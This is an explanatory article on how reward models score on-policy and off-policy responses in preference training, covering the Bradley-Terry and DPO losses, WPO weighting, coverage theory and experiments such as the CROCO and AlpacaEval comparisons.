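# How reward models judge on-policy and off-policy responses in preference training

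## What a reward model does, and what on-policy and off-policy mean

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these numbers in preference training, the stage at which a language model learns from comparisons between responses rather than from examples to copy. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action, which here is a whole response.

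Preference training is one part of post-training, the work that makes a raw text predictor useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning aligns it with human preferences, largely in style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The classic recipe for preference fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects human preferences to train a reward model, and then trains the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

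The responses that a reward model scores can come from the policy or from another source. Researchers disagree about how much the source matters, and they use the same terms for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

### Training a reward model on preference pairs

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A person does the marking, or another language model does. To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

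$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

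averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores both responses the same, the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore means little on its own, and scores from two reward models do not share a scale. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had to convert scores into ranks before comparing how different reward models treated the same responses. The loss also constrains scores only for the kinds of response that appear in the training pairs, so scores for other responses depend on how the reward model generalises.

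A reward model is usually built from a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard construction, in which developers add one linear layer on top of the supervised fine-tuned model to output a single number. Every such reward model therefore has a base model, and some of the base model's abilities seem to carry over. Malik and colleagues found, for instance, that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a 2024 model strong at mathematics, did particularly well on the mathematics part of their benchmark.

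### What the scores are for

One use is to choose pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no reinforcement learning. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

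Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the policy's starting version), and $\beta$ controls how far the policy can move from the reference model.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score plugged in. The derivation begins with the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy for that goal has a known form: it multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

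$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

with $\pi^*$ the best policy and $Z(x)$ the rescaling constant. That constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one takes the gap between two responses. In practice each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently orders the wrong way round.

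The DPO loss has no separate reward model, and in the original outline people label the pairs. Later recipes use a reward model to label them instead. Its scores determine which response is chosen and which is rejected, but standard DPO then discards the scores, so the loss doesn't account for how much higher the chosen response scored.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) relies on the reward model much more heavily. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model, then compares the result with the reward expected for that prompt. It makes better-than-expected responses more likely and worse ones less likely, while limiting the size of each update. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses, so throughout training the reward model scores responses that nobody had seen when it was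 trained.

The third use leaves the policy alone. In best-of-N, a model samples N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

Malik and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reward model only has to pick the best of the 16 responses to each prompt.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

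An on-policy response comes from the policy itself, while an off-policy response comes from another model, a person, or a much earlier version of the policy. Standard PPO scores on-policy responses. DPO accepts pairs from any source, which is a good part of its appeal because, as Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *WPO*, reusing other models' responses takes fewer resources and is easier to scale than sampling new ones throughout training.

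The phrase "the policy itself" in the definition is ambiguous because the policy changes with every update. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define on-policy strictly. In their on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, the policy updates, and the updated policy generates the next batch. They also distinguish "on-policy" from "online", because an online method can collect new data between updates and still draw some of it from other models.

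"On-policy" is often used more loosely. In *SimPO*, a variant of DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained some policies on an existing dataset of other models' responses. For policies that were already instruction-tuned, they sampled new pairs once, from the starting model, before training. They described this second setup only as closer to an on-policy setting, which seems right, since by the end of training the pairs come from an outdated version of the policy. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reuses datasets built this way and calls the responses on-policy without that caveat. In a DPO paper, "on-policy" may therefore refer to responses from either the current policy or its starting version.

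In the original DPO outline, too, the reference model writes the response pairs. But Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring its distribution closer to that of the data.

### One word for three things

So far "on-policy" has described the responses being scored. Papers also use it to describe where two other things in the pipeline come from.

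The terms on-policy and off-policy can describe the responses that a reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model trained on pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where PPO starts. At the first update, the reward model's training data match the policy. The policy then changes but the data do not, so the data become off-policy even though every response the reward model now scores is on-policy. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the responses a model was trained on and those it now scores. The paper shows that adding more responses from the starting model does not necessarily fix this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the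 starting model's responses is generally not the best one for the later policy's.

The other is the reward model's base model. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and called a reward model "on policy" if its base was a Tulu 3 model, and "off policy" if its base was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. (Both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so the distinction here depends on the post-training recipe.) They report much worse PPO results with the Llama-based reward models. In an appendix, they also refer to "on-policy completions" in a reward model's training data, which is a different sense again. "Same-lineage reward model" is a less confusing name for one built from the policy's starting model or a close relative.

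These origins can vary independently. In two of their PPO runs, Malik and colleagues used reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself but trained only on the Skywork mixture, about 80,000 pairs drawn from existing preference datasets. The policy's responses were on-policy and the reward models were same-lineage, but the training pairs had been collected for other purposes. Calling this setup simply "on-policy" or "off-policy" would leave out most of the relevant information.

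### How a pair gets built

Wang and colleagues follow the usual recipe for DPO. They take a prompt from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from many models, sample five responses, and score them with ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and they discard the other three. Meng and colleagues had used the same procedure a year earlier for their instruction-tuned policies, with a sampling temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how random the output is). They scored responses with PairRM, a smaller reward model, for Llama 3 and Mistral, and with ArmoRM for Gemma 2. The policies in the two papers are Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and versions of Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier.

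Suppose the five scores are 0.11, 0.14, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.13. The fourth response is then labelled "chosen" and the third "rejected". "Chosen" means only that this reward model scored the response highest of the five. If the policy cannot solve the problem, all five answers may be wrong, and one of them is still labelled "chosen". Taking the two extremes probably also favours responses that the reward model misjudges, since a badly overrated response is likely to get the highest score.

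To make off-policy pairs, one runs the same procedure with another model writing the responses. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from 2024. A hybrid pool can combine four responses from the policy with one from a stronger model. The reward model's scores then also determine how often the stronger model's response becomes the chosen one, so any tendency to score one model's writing higher than another's directly affects the training data.

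### Measuring how on-policy a response is

An off-policy response from another model can be close to what the policy would have written or very far from it. Standard DPO counts every pair equally. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a method by Zhou and colleagues, instead multiplies each pair's DPO loss by two weights, one for each response. A response's weight is larger when the policy is more likely to produce it.

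The obvious weight is the response's probability under the policy. For a text of several hundred tokens (the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time) that number is vanishingly small, and it varies wildly between pairs. Averaging the log probability over tokens fixes the scale and leaves another problem. Some prompts allow many reasonable continuations, so the policy spreads its probability thinly and even its own responses get low weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the probability that a randomly sampled token would have on average at that position. That average is the sum of squared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because a token with probability $p$ turns up a fraction $p$ of the time and contributes $p$ when it does. The consistency weight is

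$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and everything written so far, and $s_t$ is the sum of squared probabilities at that position.

If the policy assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at one position, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

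| Token | Probability | Probability divided by 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The weight can exceed 1, since a response made up of the most likely tokens at positions like this one would have a weight of 1.30. Wang and colleagues, who borrow the weight to measure distribution shift, give its range as 0 to approximately 1. If the policy samples at random, the ratio averages exactly 1, but the formula averages logarithms, which lowers the result. With these three probabilities, a long sampled response would have a weight near 0.83. Ratios are close to 1 at positions where the policy is nearly certain, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues usually see weights above 0.9 for on-policy responses, compared with less than 0.6 for off-policy ones.

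Because the weight is an average over tokens, it can stay high even when a small part of the response is unusual for the policy. In a response of 100 tokens where 99 have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 0.001, the weight is still 0.93. The weight also doesn't measure quality, so a fluent wrong answer in the policy's usual style gets a high weight.

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weighting is not a proper correction for off-policy data. The standard correction, importance weighting, divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out the division. Suppose the old model wrote response A with probability 0.5 and response B with probability 0.1, while the current policy would write them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2. The old data contain five As for every B, but the current policy would produce five As for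 every four Bs. Importance weights of 0.5 and 2 restore that balance. Weighting by 0.25 and 0.2 gives A more than six times B's influence, which is worse than not weighting. By their analysis, WPO's scheme is correct only if the model that wrote the data was equally likely to write any response. The objection concerns WPO as a training method, and the consistency weight can still serve as a rough gauge of how typical a response is for the policy.

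### Where the views part

- Does a response teach the policy more because the policy could have written it, or because it is good? Zhou and colleagues hold that pairs far from the policy are less informative. Wang and colleagues reply that a policy's own responses can be no better than the policy, and that a stronger model can supply better ones.
- If on-policy responses do help, how fresh must they be? When Meng and colleagues used the policy's own responses, they sampled once, before training, while Kim and colleagues argue that much of the gain comes from sampling again after each update.
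- Is the reward model the thing to fit to the policy? One could match its training responses to what the policy now writes, as Ackermann and colleagues propose, or match its base model, as Malik and colleagues recommend for PPO.
- Can one reward model fairly compare responses by different writers? The case for borrowing better responses usually measures "better" by a reward model's score, so it needs the answer to be yes, at least roughly.

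## The case for training on the policy's own responses

Preference training moves probability from some responses to others. On one view, this makes the policy's own responses the best training material, however highly a reward model scores responses from other sources. A pair of responses is useful when it discourages something the policy actually does or encourages something it can nearly do already. Another model's answer may be excellent, but if the policy would almost never write it, training on it mostly changes the probability of text that no user will see. *WPO* (Zhou et al.) takes roughly this position and therefore gives less weight to pairs the policy is unlikely to produce.

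The argument is about what a training update does to an improbable response, so the place to check it is the gradient.

### What one DPO update does

Write $h$ for the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss:

$$h = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Each of the two terms is known as a response's implicit reward. The loss is $-\log \sigma(h)$, and its derivative with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$. Only the $\pi_\theta$ terms change with the policy's parameters $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

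$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-h) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \right]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-h)$, is close to 0 once the policy has moved far in the right direction since training began, and close to 1 if it has moved far in the wrong one. The weight measures movement relative to the reference model, so it doesn't depend directly on how probable either response is.

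Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the log-ratio term in DPO is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, whatever the preference data. Training normally starts at that point, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, including pairs of responses that the policy would never have written.

A toy case shows what happens next. Suppose a policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, and has a separate logit (the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability) for each. The DPO update then raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, regardless of their probabilities. With a push of 1 in each direction, the probabilities become:

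| Training pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| B chosen, A rejected | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| B chosen, C rejected | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| C chosen, A rejected | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The policy writes A most of the time, so rejecting A raises B's probability far more than rejecting C does. Choosing C over A raises C's probability only from 1% to 4%. Most of the probability that A loses goes to B, which wasn't in the pair, so if B is a bad response, the update has made it more likely.

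A fixed dataset may never correct that mistake. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes this as the "never-sampled" issue: if a bad response is missing from the data, no update pushes it down, even when the policy comes to favour it. Sampling from the current policy makes the correction close to automatic, because a response with high probability is likely to turn up in the next batch, where the reward model can mark it as rejected. (This assumes that the reward model recognises it as bad.)

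Real language models write one token at a time. At a given position, the gradient of a chosen token's log probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001, so responses that are improbable under the policy tend to produce large gradients. The same holds for rejected responses, so DPO can make large updates to suppress text that the policy was unlikely to write. Because all responses share parameters, these updates also affect the model's other responses.

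### Does the gradient vanish for off-policy responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *P²-DPO* that off-policy chosen responses produce no gradient at all. They argue for training vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pairs the models generate themselves. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small $\epsilon$. They argue that as the reference probability of a chosen response goes to zero, its implicit reward $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes to infinity. Then $h$ also goes to infinity, the weight $\sigma(-h)$ goes to zero, and the update disappears for the examples that would have been most informative.

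The argument fails at the limit, which shrinks $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while holding $\pi_\theta$ fixed, even though the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. If the reference model gives a response a probability of $10^{-200}$, the policy initially does too, so the ratio is 1, the implicit reward is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight can vanish only after the policy has made the chosen response much more probable relative to the rejected one.

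A weaker version of the worry does hold up, since DPO can fit a pair without teaching the policy to produce the chosen response. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a chosen response of 300 tokens whose probability rises from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-185}$ while the rejected response's probability stays the same. This requires raising each token's probability by only about 12%. Now $h$ is 3.45 and the weight has dropped to 0.03, so the pair contributes little to further training. Yet the policy still won't write the chosen response, since its own typical responses of that length might have probabilities nearer $10^{-80}$.

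Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO cannot teach a response that the reference model would never generate, because the penalty for moving away from the reference would become infinite. This holds only if the reference probability is exactly zero, and a softmax gives every token some probability. However, a very improbable response does need a very large reward advantage. The ideal policy for the RLHF goal scales each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so when $\beta = 0.1$, a response that starts out $10^{100}$ times less probable than its rivals needs a reward advantage of about 23 to catch up. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that advantage means a judge would have to prefer the response in all but about one in ten billion comparisons.

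On hallucination benchmarks, their method beat baselines trained on human feedback. But its pairs differ from the usual ones in more than who wrote the responses. The model writes the chosen answer with an enhanced view of the image and the rejected one with a degraded view, so the result can't isolate the effect of authorship.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports a measurement that is consistent with the weaker version of the argument. It compares the reference model's log probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses to UltraFeedback prompts. With the dataset's original responses, which came from other models, the gap between the two varies widely. When the model being trained regenerates the responses, the gap is closer to zero on average and varies less. If the gap is small, a moderate shift toward the chosen response is enough to make the policy prefer it. If the reference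 model strongly favors the rejected response, the same shift lowers the loss just as much but leaves the rejected response more probable.

### When fresh samples help

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the usual citation for the on-policy view. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues asked when it helps to draw new responses from the policy during training. It isn't obvious that this should ever help, because the reward model that scores the new responses was trained on the same preference data that an offline method would use directly, so the new responses add no human judgement.

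The first experiment used a bandit problem, a toy setting in which the learner gives one response and immediately gets a reward. Each response was a string of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the learner had access to the true reward. One reward function, $R_1$, peaked where the starting policy put little probability. The other, $R_2$, peaked close to the policy's most likely responses. The training method sampled several responses and fine-tuned the policy on the best. The experimenters fixed the total number of samples and varied how many they drew at a time. With large batches, later updates used responses from an outdated policy. Small, frequent batches did better for both reward functions, but outdated samples did much less damage with $R_2$.

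The next experiments used language models and rewards based on response length, so that the true reward remained known even though PPO was optimising a learned reward model:

- *Min Length* rewarded short responses, which the starting policy rarely wrote. Fresher samples led to shorter responses in fewer updates.
- *Mode Length* rewarded responses near the dataset's average of 203 tokens. Freshness made little difference for PPO, and with other algorithms the freshest runs were sometimes unstable.
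- *Skew Length* also rewarded short responses, but the experimenters truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data looked unlike the policy's output. Fresher samples won again, with larger gaps in the reward model's score than in Min Length.

On-policy sampling therefore mattered most when the starting policy was unlikely to produce high-reward responses. A full-scale test was consistent with this. Tajwar and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, a small model from 2023, to write two responses to each prompt from AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference-learning benchmark. A separate "gold" reward model labelled the pairs and later scored the results. Sampling from the current policy more often gave higher gold reward with two training algorithms, REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) and reward-weighted regression.

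These experiments varied how old the responses were, taking off-policy samples from an earlier version of the same policy. People often cite the paper as evidence about samples from a different model, which is a separate question. An earlier version of the policy is by construction a mediocre source at best, whereas a stronger model might directly supply the rare high-reward responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports cases where off-policy data outperform on-policy data.

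Fresher samples do not always give better results. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps on each batch of samples as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's correction for off-policy samples, which stops a response from contributing once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. The method that fine-tunes on the best samples did better with two steps than with one, but heavy reuse hurt its performance.

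They also tried DPO with fresh pairs from the current policy, labelled by the reward model. In Min Length and Skew Length, this converged faster and to a better policy than DPO on the fixed dataset or PPO. In Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly. Their explanation for the improvement is that sampling covers more of the response space, while lowering the probability of the rejected response makes better use of the samples.

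One finding from Tajwar and colleagues complicates the case for self-generated pairs. When they trained Pythia-1.4B with ordinary DPO on the AlpacaFarm pairs, both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable, and the lost probability went to responses outside the data, as it did to B in the toy example. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. They think the results differed because the UltraFeedback responses come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and so differ more from each other. Two samples from one policy often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The two runs also differed in model size and data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

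*3D-Properties* (2024) tested whether it matters who wrote the responses, rather than how old they are, by comparing all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses to problems from the MATH dataset. Training was most stable and gave the best results when the policy had written both responses. But the off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, which the paper describes as an earlier model with limited capabilities, and the off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's worked solutions. A policy can probably learn to tell a textbook solution from a weak model's attempt by style alone. The experiment shows that this off-policy data was worse, but not that responses from a strong model would be.

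### Coverage, and why sampling again might help

Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why DPO might improve when the policy generates new pairs after every update. Their explanation relies on coverage, which describes how much can be learned about a target policy, here the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, from a sampling policy's responses.

The theory represents each response by a list of features. $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of those features when $\pi$ writes the responses, so it records how much the responses vary in each direction. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by the sampling policy $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

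$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

The target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones in any direction, so a lower $C$ is better. If the target would write no response more than 50 times as often as the sampling policy does, $C$ is at most 50. If the target often gives responses that the sampling policy almost never gives, $C$ can be very large, and most sampled pairs then carry little information about those responses.

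On-policy training can improve its own coverage. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target. Policies close to the target have better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and moves the policy closer still. Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size. Their assumptions are:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotator labels pairs according to the true preferences.
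- The policy is a linear softmax, meaning that it multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{\theta \cdot \phi}$, where $\phi$ is the fixed feature list and $\theta$ the weights to learn. The target belongs to this family, with weights no larger than a bound $R$.
- The target's own responses vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage worsens in a reasonably regular way as the policy gets further from the target.

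Any method that uses only samples from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to get the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target's, where $C$ is the worst coverage within the allowed range. On-policy DPO needs about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C$, whichever is larger. If $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and we ignore the constants, the offline method needs 100,000 pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about four rounds of 2,500, or 10,000 in total. On-policy DPO needs fewer because its batch size depends on the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whereas the offline method has to multiply $C$ by $1/\varepsilon^2$.

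This is a good argument for sampling again, but a weaker one against using other models' responses. The first batch must still contain at least $C$ pairs, so a policy that almost never writes good responses starts badly either way. Kim and colleagues say that if a different language model wrote the offline data, that model's coverage should replace the starting policy's in the lower bound. A model whose responses resemble the target's more closely could therefore supply better data than the policy can. This is part of the appeal of InCo-DPO, in which a stronger model can begin a response that the policy finishes.

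The same paper also constructs an off-policy source that helps. Its hybrid method draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that can be computed before training. The fixed distribution spreads its samples to minimise uncertainty in every feature direction, regardless of their quality. With this method, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. In theory, then, a purely on-policy method is not the best one, but it's hard to see how to use the hybrid method with a real language model, because computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate solution for every prompt.

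The case for on-policy training also assumes that the preference labels are correct. On-policy DPO converges on the annotator's preferences even when the annotator is wrong. If a reward model provides the labels, each round of training would reinforce any consistent bias it has.

### EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's responses

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether it matters which model wrote the responses, in *CROCO*, a study of preference training in several languages. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The top response became the chosen one, as usual, but the rejected one was the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean for that prompt. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, once on its own responses and once on responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

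They predicted that whether the data was on-policy would matter more than the quality of the model that generated it, and they read the results as confirming this. The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on EuroEval, a set of multilingual tests. "One" means training used only the language in that row, and "all" means it used all seven.

| Language | Own responses, one | Own responses, all | aya-3B's responses, one | aya-3B's responses, all |
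|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| English | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Mean | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

EuroLLM-9B improves slightly more on average when trained on its own responses than on aya-3B's. It improves in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses and in 8 of 14 with aya-3B's. The largest gain from aya-3B's responses, 1.7 points in Danish, is bigger than either Danish gain from EuroLLM-9B's own. The single-language averages depend heavily on Italian, where EuroEval had only three tests and the score on one of them rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Without Italian, the two single-language averages are the same, at about 0.2, but EuroLLM-9B's own responses still have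 an advantage of about half a point in the all-language runs.

Even if the difference is real, it may not come from which model wrote the responses. The reward model gave aya-3B's responses lower average scores in every language, which Zhang, Basirat and Elliott attribute to the model's smaller size. The off-policy data were therefore also worse, at least by the measure used to select them. The sampling temperature differed too, at 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B and 0.1 for aya-3B. At 0.1 a model tends to give nearly the same answer every time, which would leave less contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott report a comparable spread of scores for the two models, but they measure it across all prompts in a language, and that spread can be wide even if the 64 responses to each prompt are almost identical.

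Another result in the paper suggests that aya-3B's responses may just be weak training data for any model. When aya-3B trained on its own responses, which is fully on-policy by the paper's definition, its largest gain was 0.6 points. (The text reports 11 improvements out of 14 for aya-3B, but the scores in the tables show 7.) A smaller model may have less room to improve, so this result isn't decisive either.

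The paper argues that the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy data, but the only off-policy test trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's responses. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's higher-scoring responses would have shown whether the effect comes from authorship or response quality. If it comes from authorship, those responses should help aya-3B less than its own. A second 9B model with similar reward scores, sampled at the same temperature, would also have been a better-controlled source of off-policy responses for EuroLLM-9B.

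Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared pairs sampled once before training with pairs sampled throughout training. The coverage theory predicts that the fresh samples should do clearly better. On the Danish tests, EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points with the fixed pairs but stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score with the fresh ones. The researchers suspect that repeated sampling amplified the reward model's biases, which would be consistent with the theory because it assumes accurate labels, but they didn't test this. The fresh-sample run covered one language and used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as suggestive.

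## The case for better responses from other models

The aya-3B experiment tested outside responses that scored lower, on average, than the policy's own. People who recommend outside responses usually have a stronger model in mind, one that can produce correct answers the policy rarely finds. Suppose a policy solves a maths problem 1% of the time. Five samples will contain a correct answer only about 5% of the time, and even 64 samples will contain one less than half the time. A model that solves the problem 60% of the time will probably give a correct answer on the first try, which may justify the distribution shift.

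Responses from other models may also help by providing more contrast. Two samples from one policy can be so alike that the "chosen" label reflects little more than noise in the reward model. Answers from two different models usually differ more clearly, and DPO learns from the difference. If this argument is right, the chosen response can be useful for training without being better than what the policy would write.

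### Which models gained from outside responses

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared on-policy and off-policy data on policies of very different ability. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's original responses, and the on-policy pairs were two samples per prompt from the current policy. The same judge, PairRM, labelled both sets. Each policy went through two rounds of DPO, in every combination of the two kinds of data, and the researchers drew new on-policy samples before the second round.

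They measured progress with AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 judge compares the policy's answer with one from GPT-4. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. All five policies date from 2024 or earlier. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM ranked the policy's response above an UltraFeedback response.

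| Starting point | Score before | Change, off-policy data | Change, on-policy data | Policy's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| after off-policy round | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| after on-policy round | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| after off-policy round | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| after on-policy round | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
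| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| after off-policy round | 6.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| after on-policy round | 4.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | +1.8 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| after off-policy round | 7.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | 0.47 |
| after on-policy round | 4.9 | +2.2 | +0.9 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.22 |
| after off-policy round | 1.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 | 0.26 |
| after on-policy round | 1.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 | 0.24 |

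(For Qwen's second off-policy round the paper prints a gain of 3.9, which it measures from the original model rather than from the start of that round.)

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained about three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's responses as from its own. After one round of training on UltraFeedback's responses, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr reached 33.3 with off-policy data followed by on-policy data, but only 19.2 with two on-policy rounds. Llama 3 got its best result from two on-policy rounds, so it had no such benefit from starting with off-policy data.

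The other three policies barely learned the task. At a win rate of 5%, chance can move the score by most of a point, so the individual differences mean little. Still, off-policy data produced the higher score in all nine comparisons.

The researchers explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy barely reflects the reward model's preferences, so its own samples rarely score well and it learns more from diverse data. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the policy can already produce high-scoring responses, and data quality matters more.

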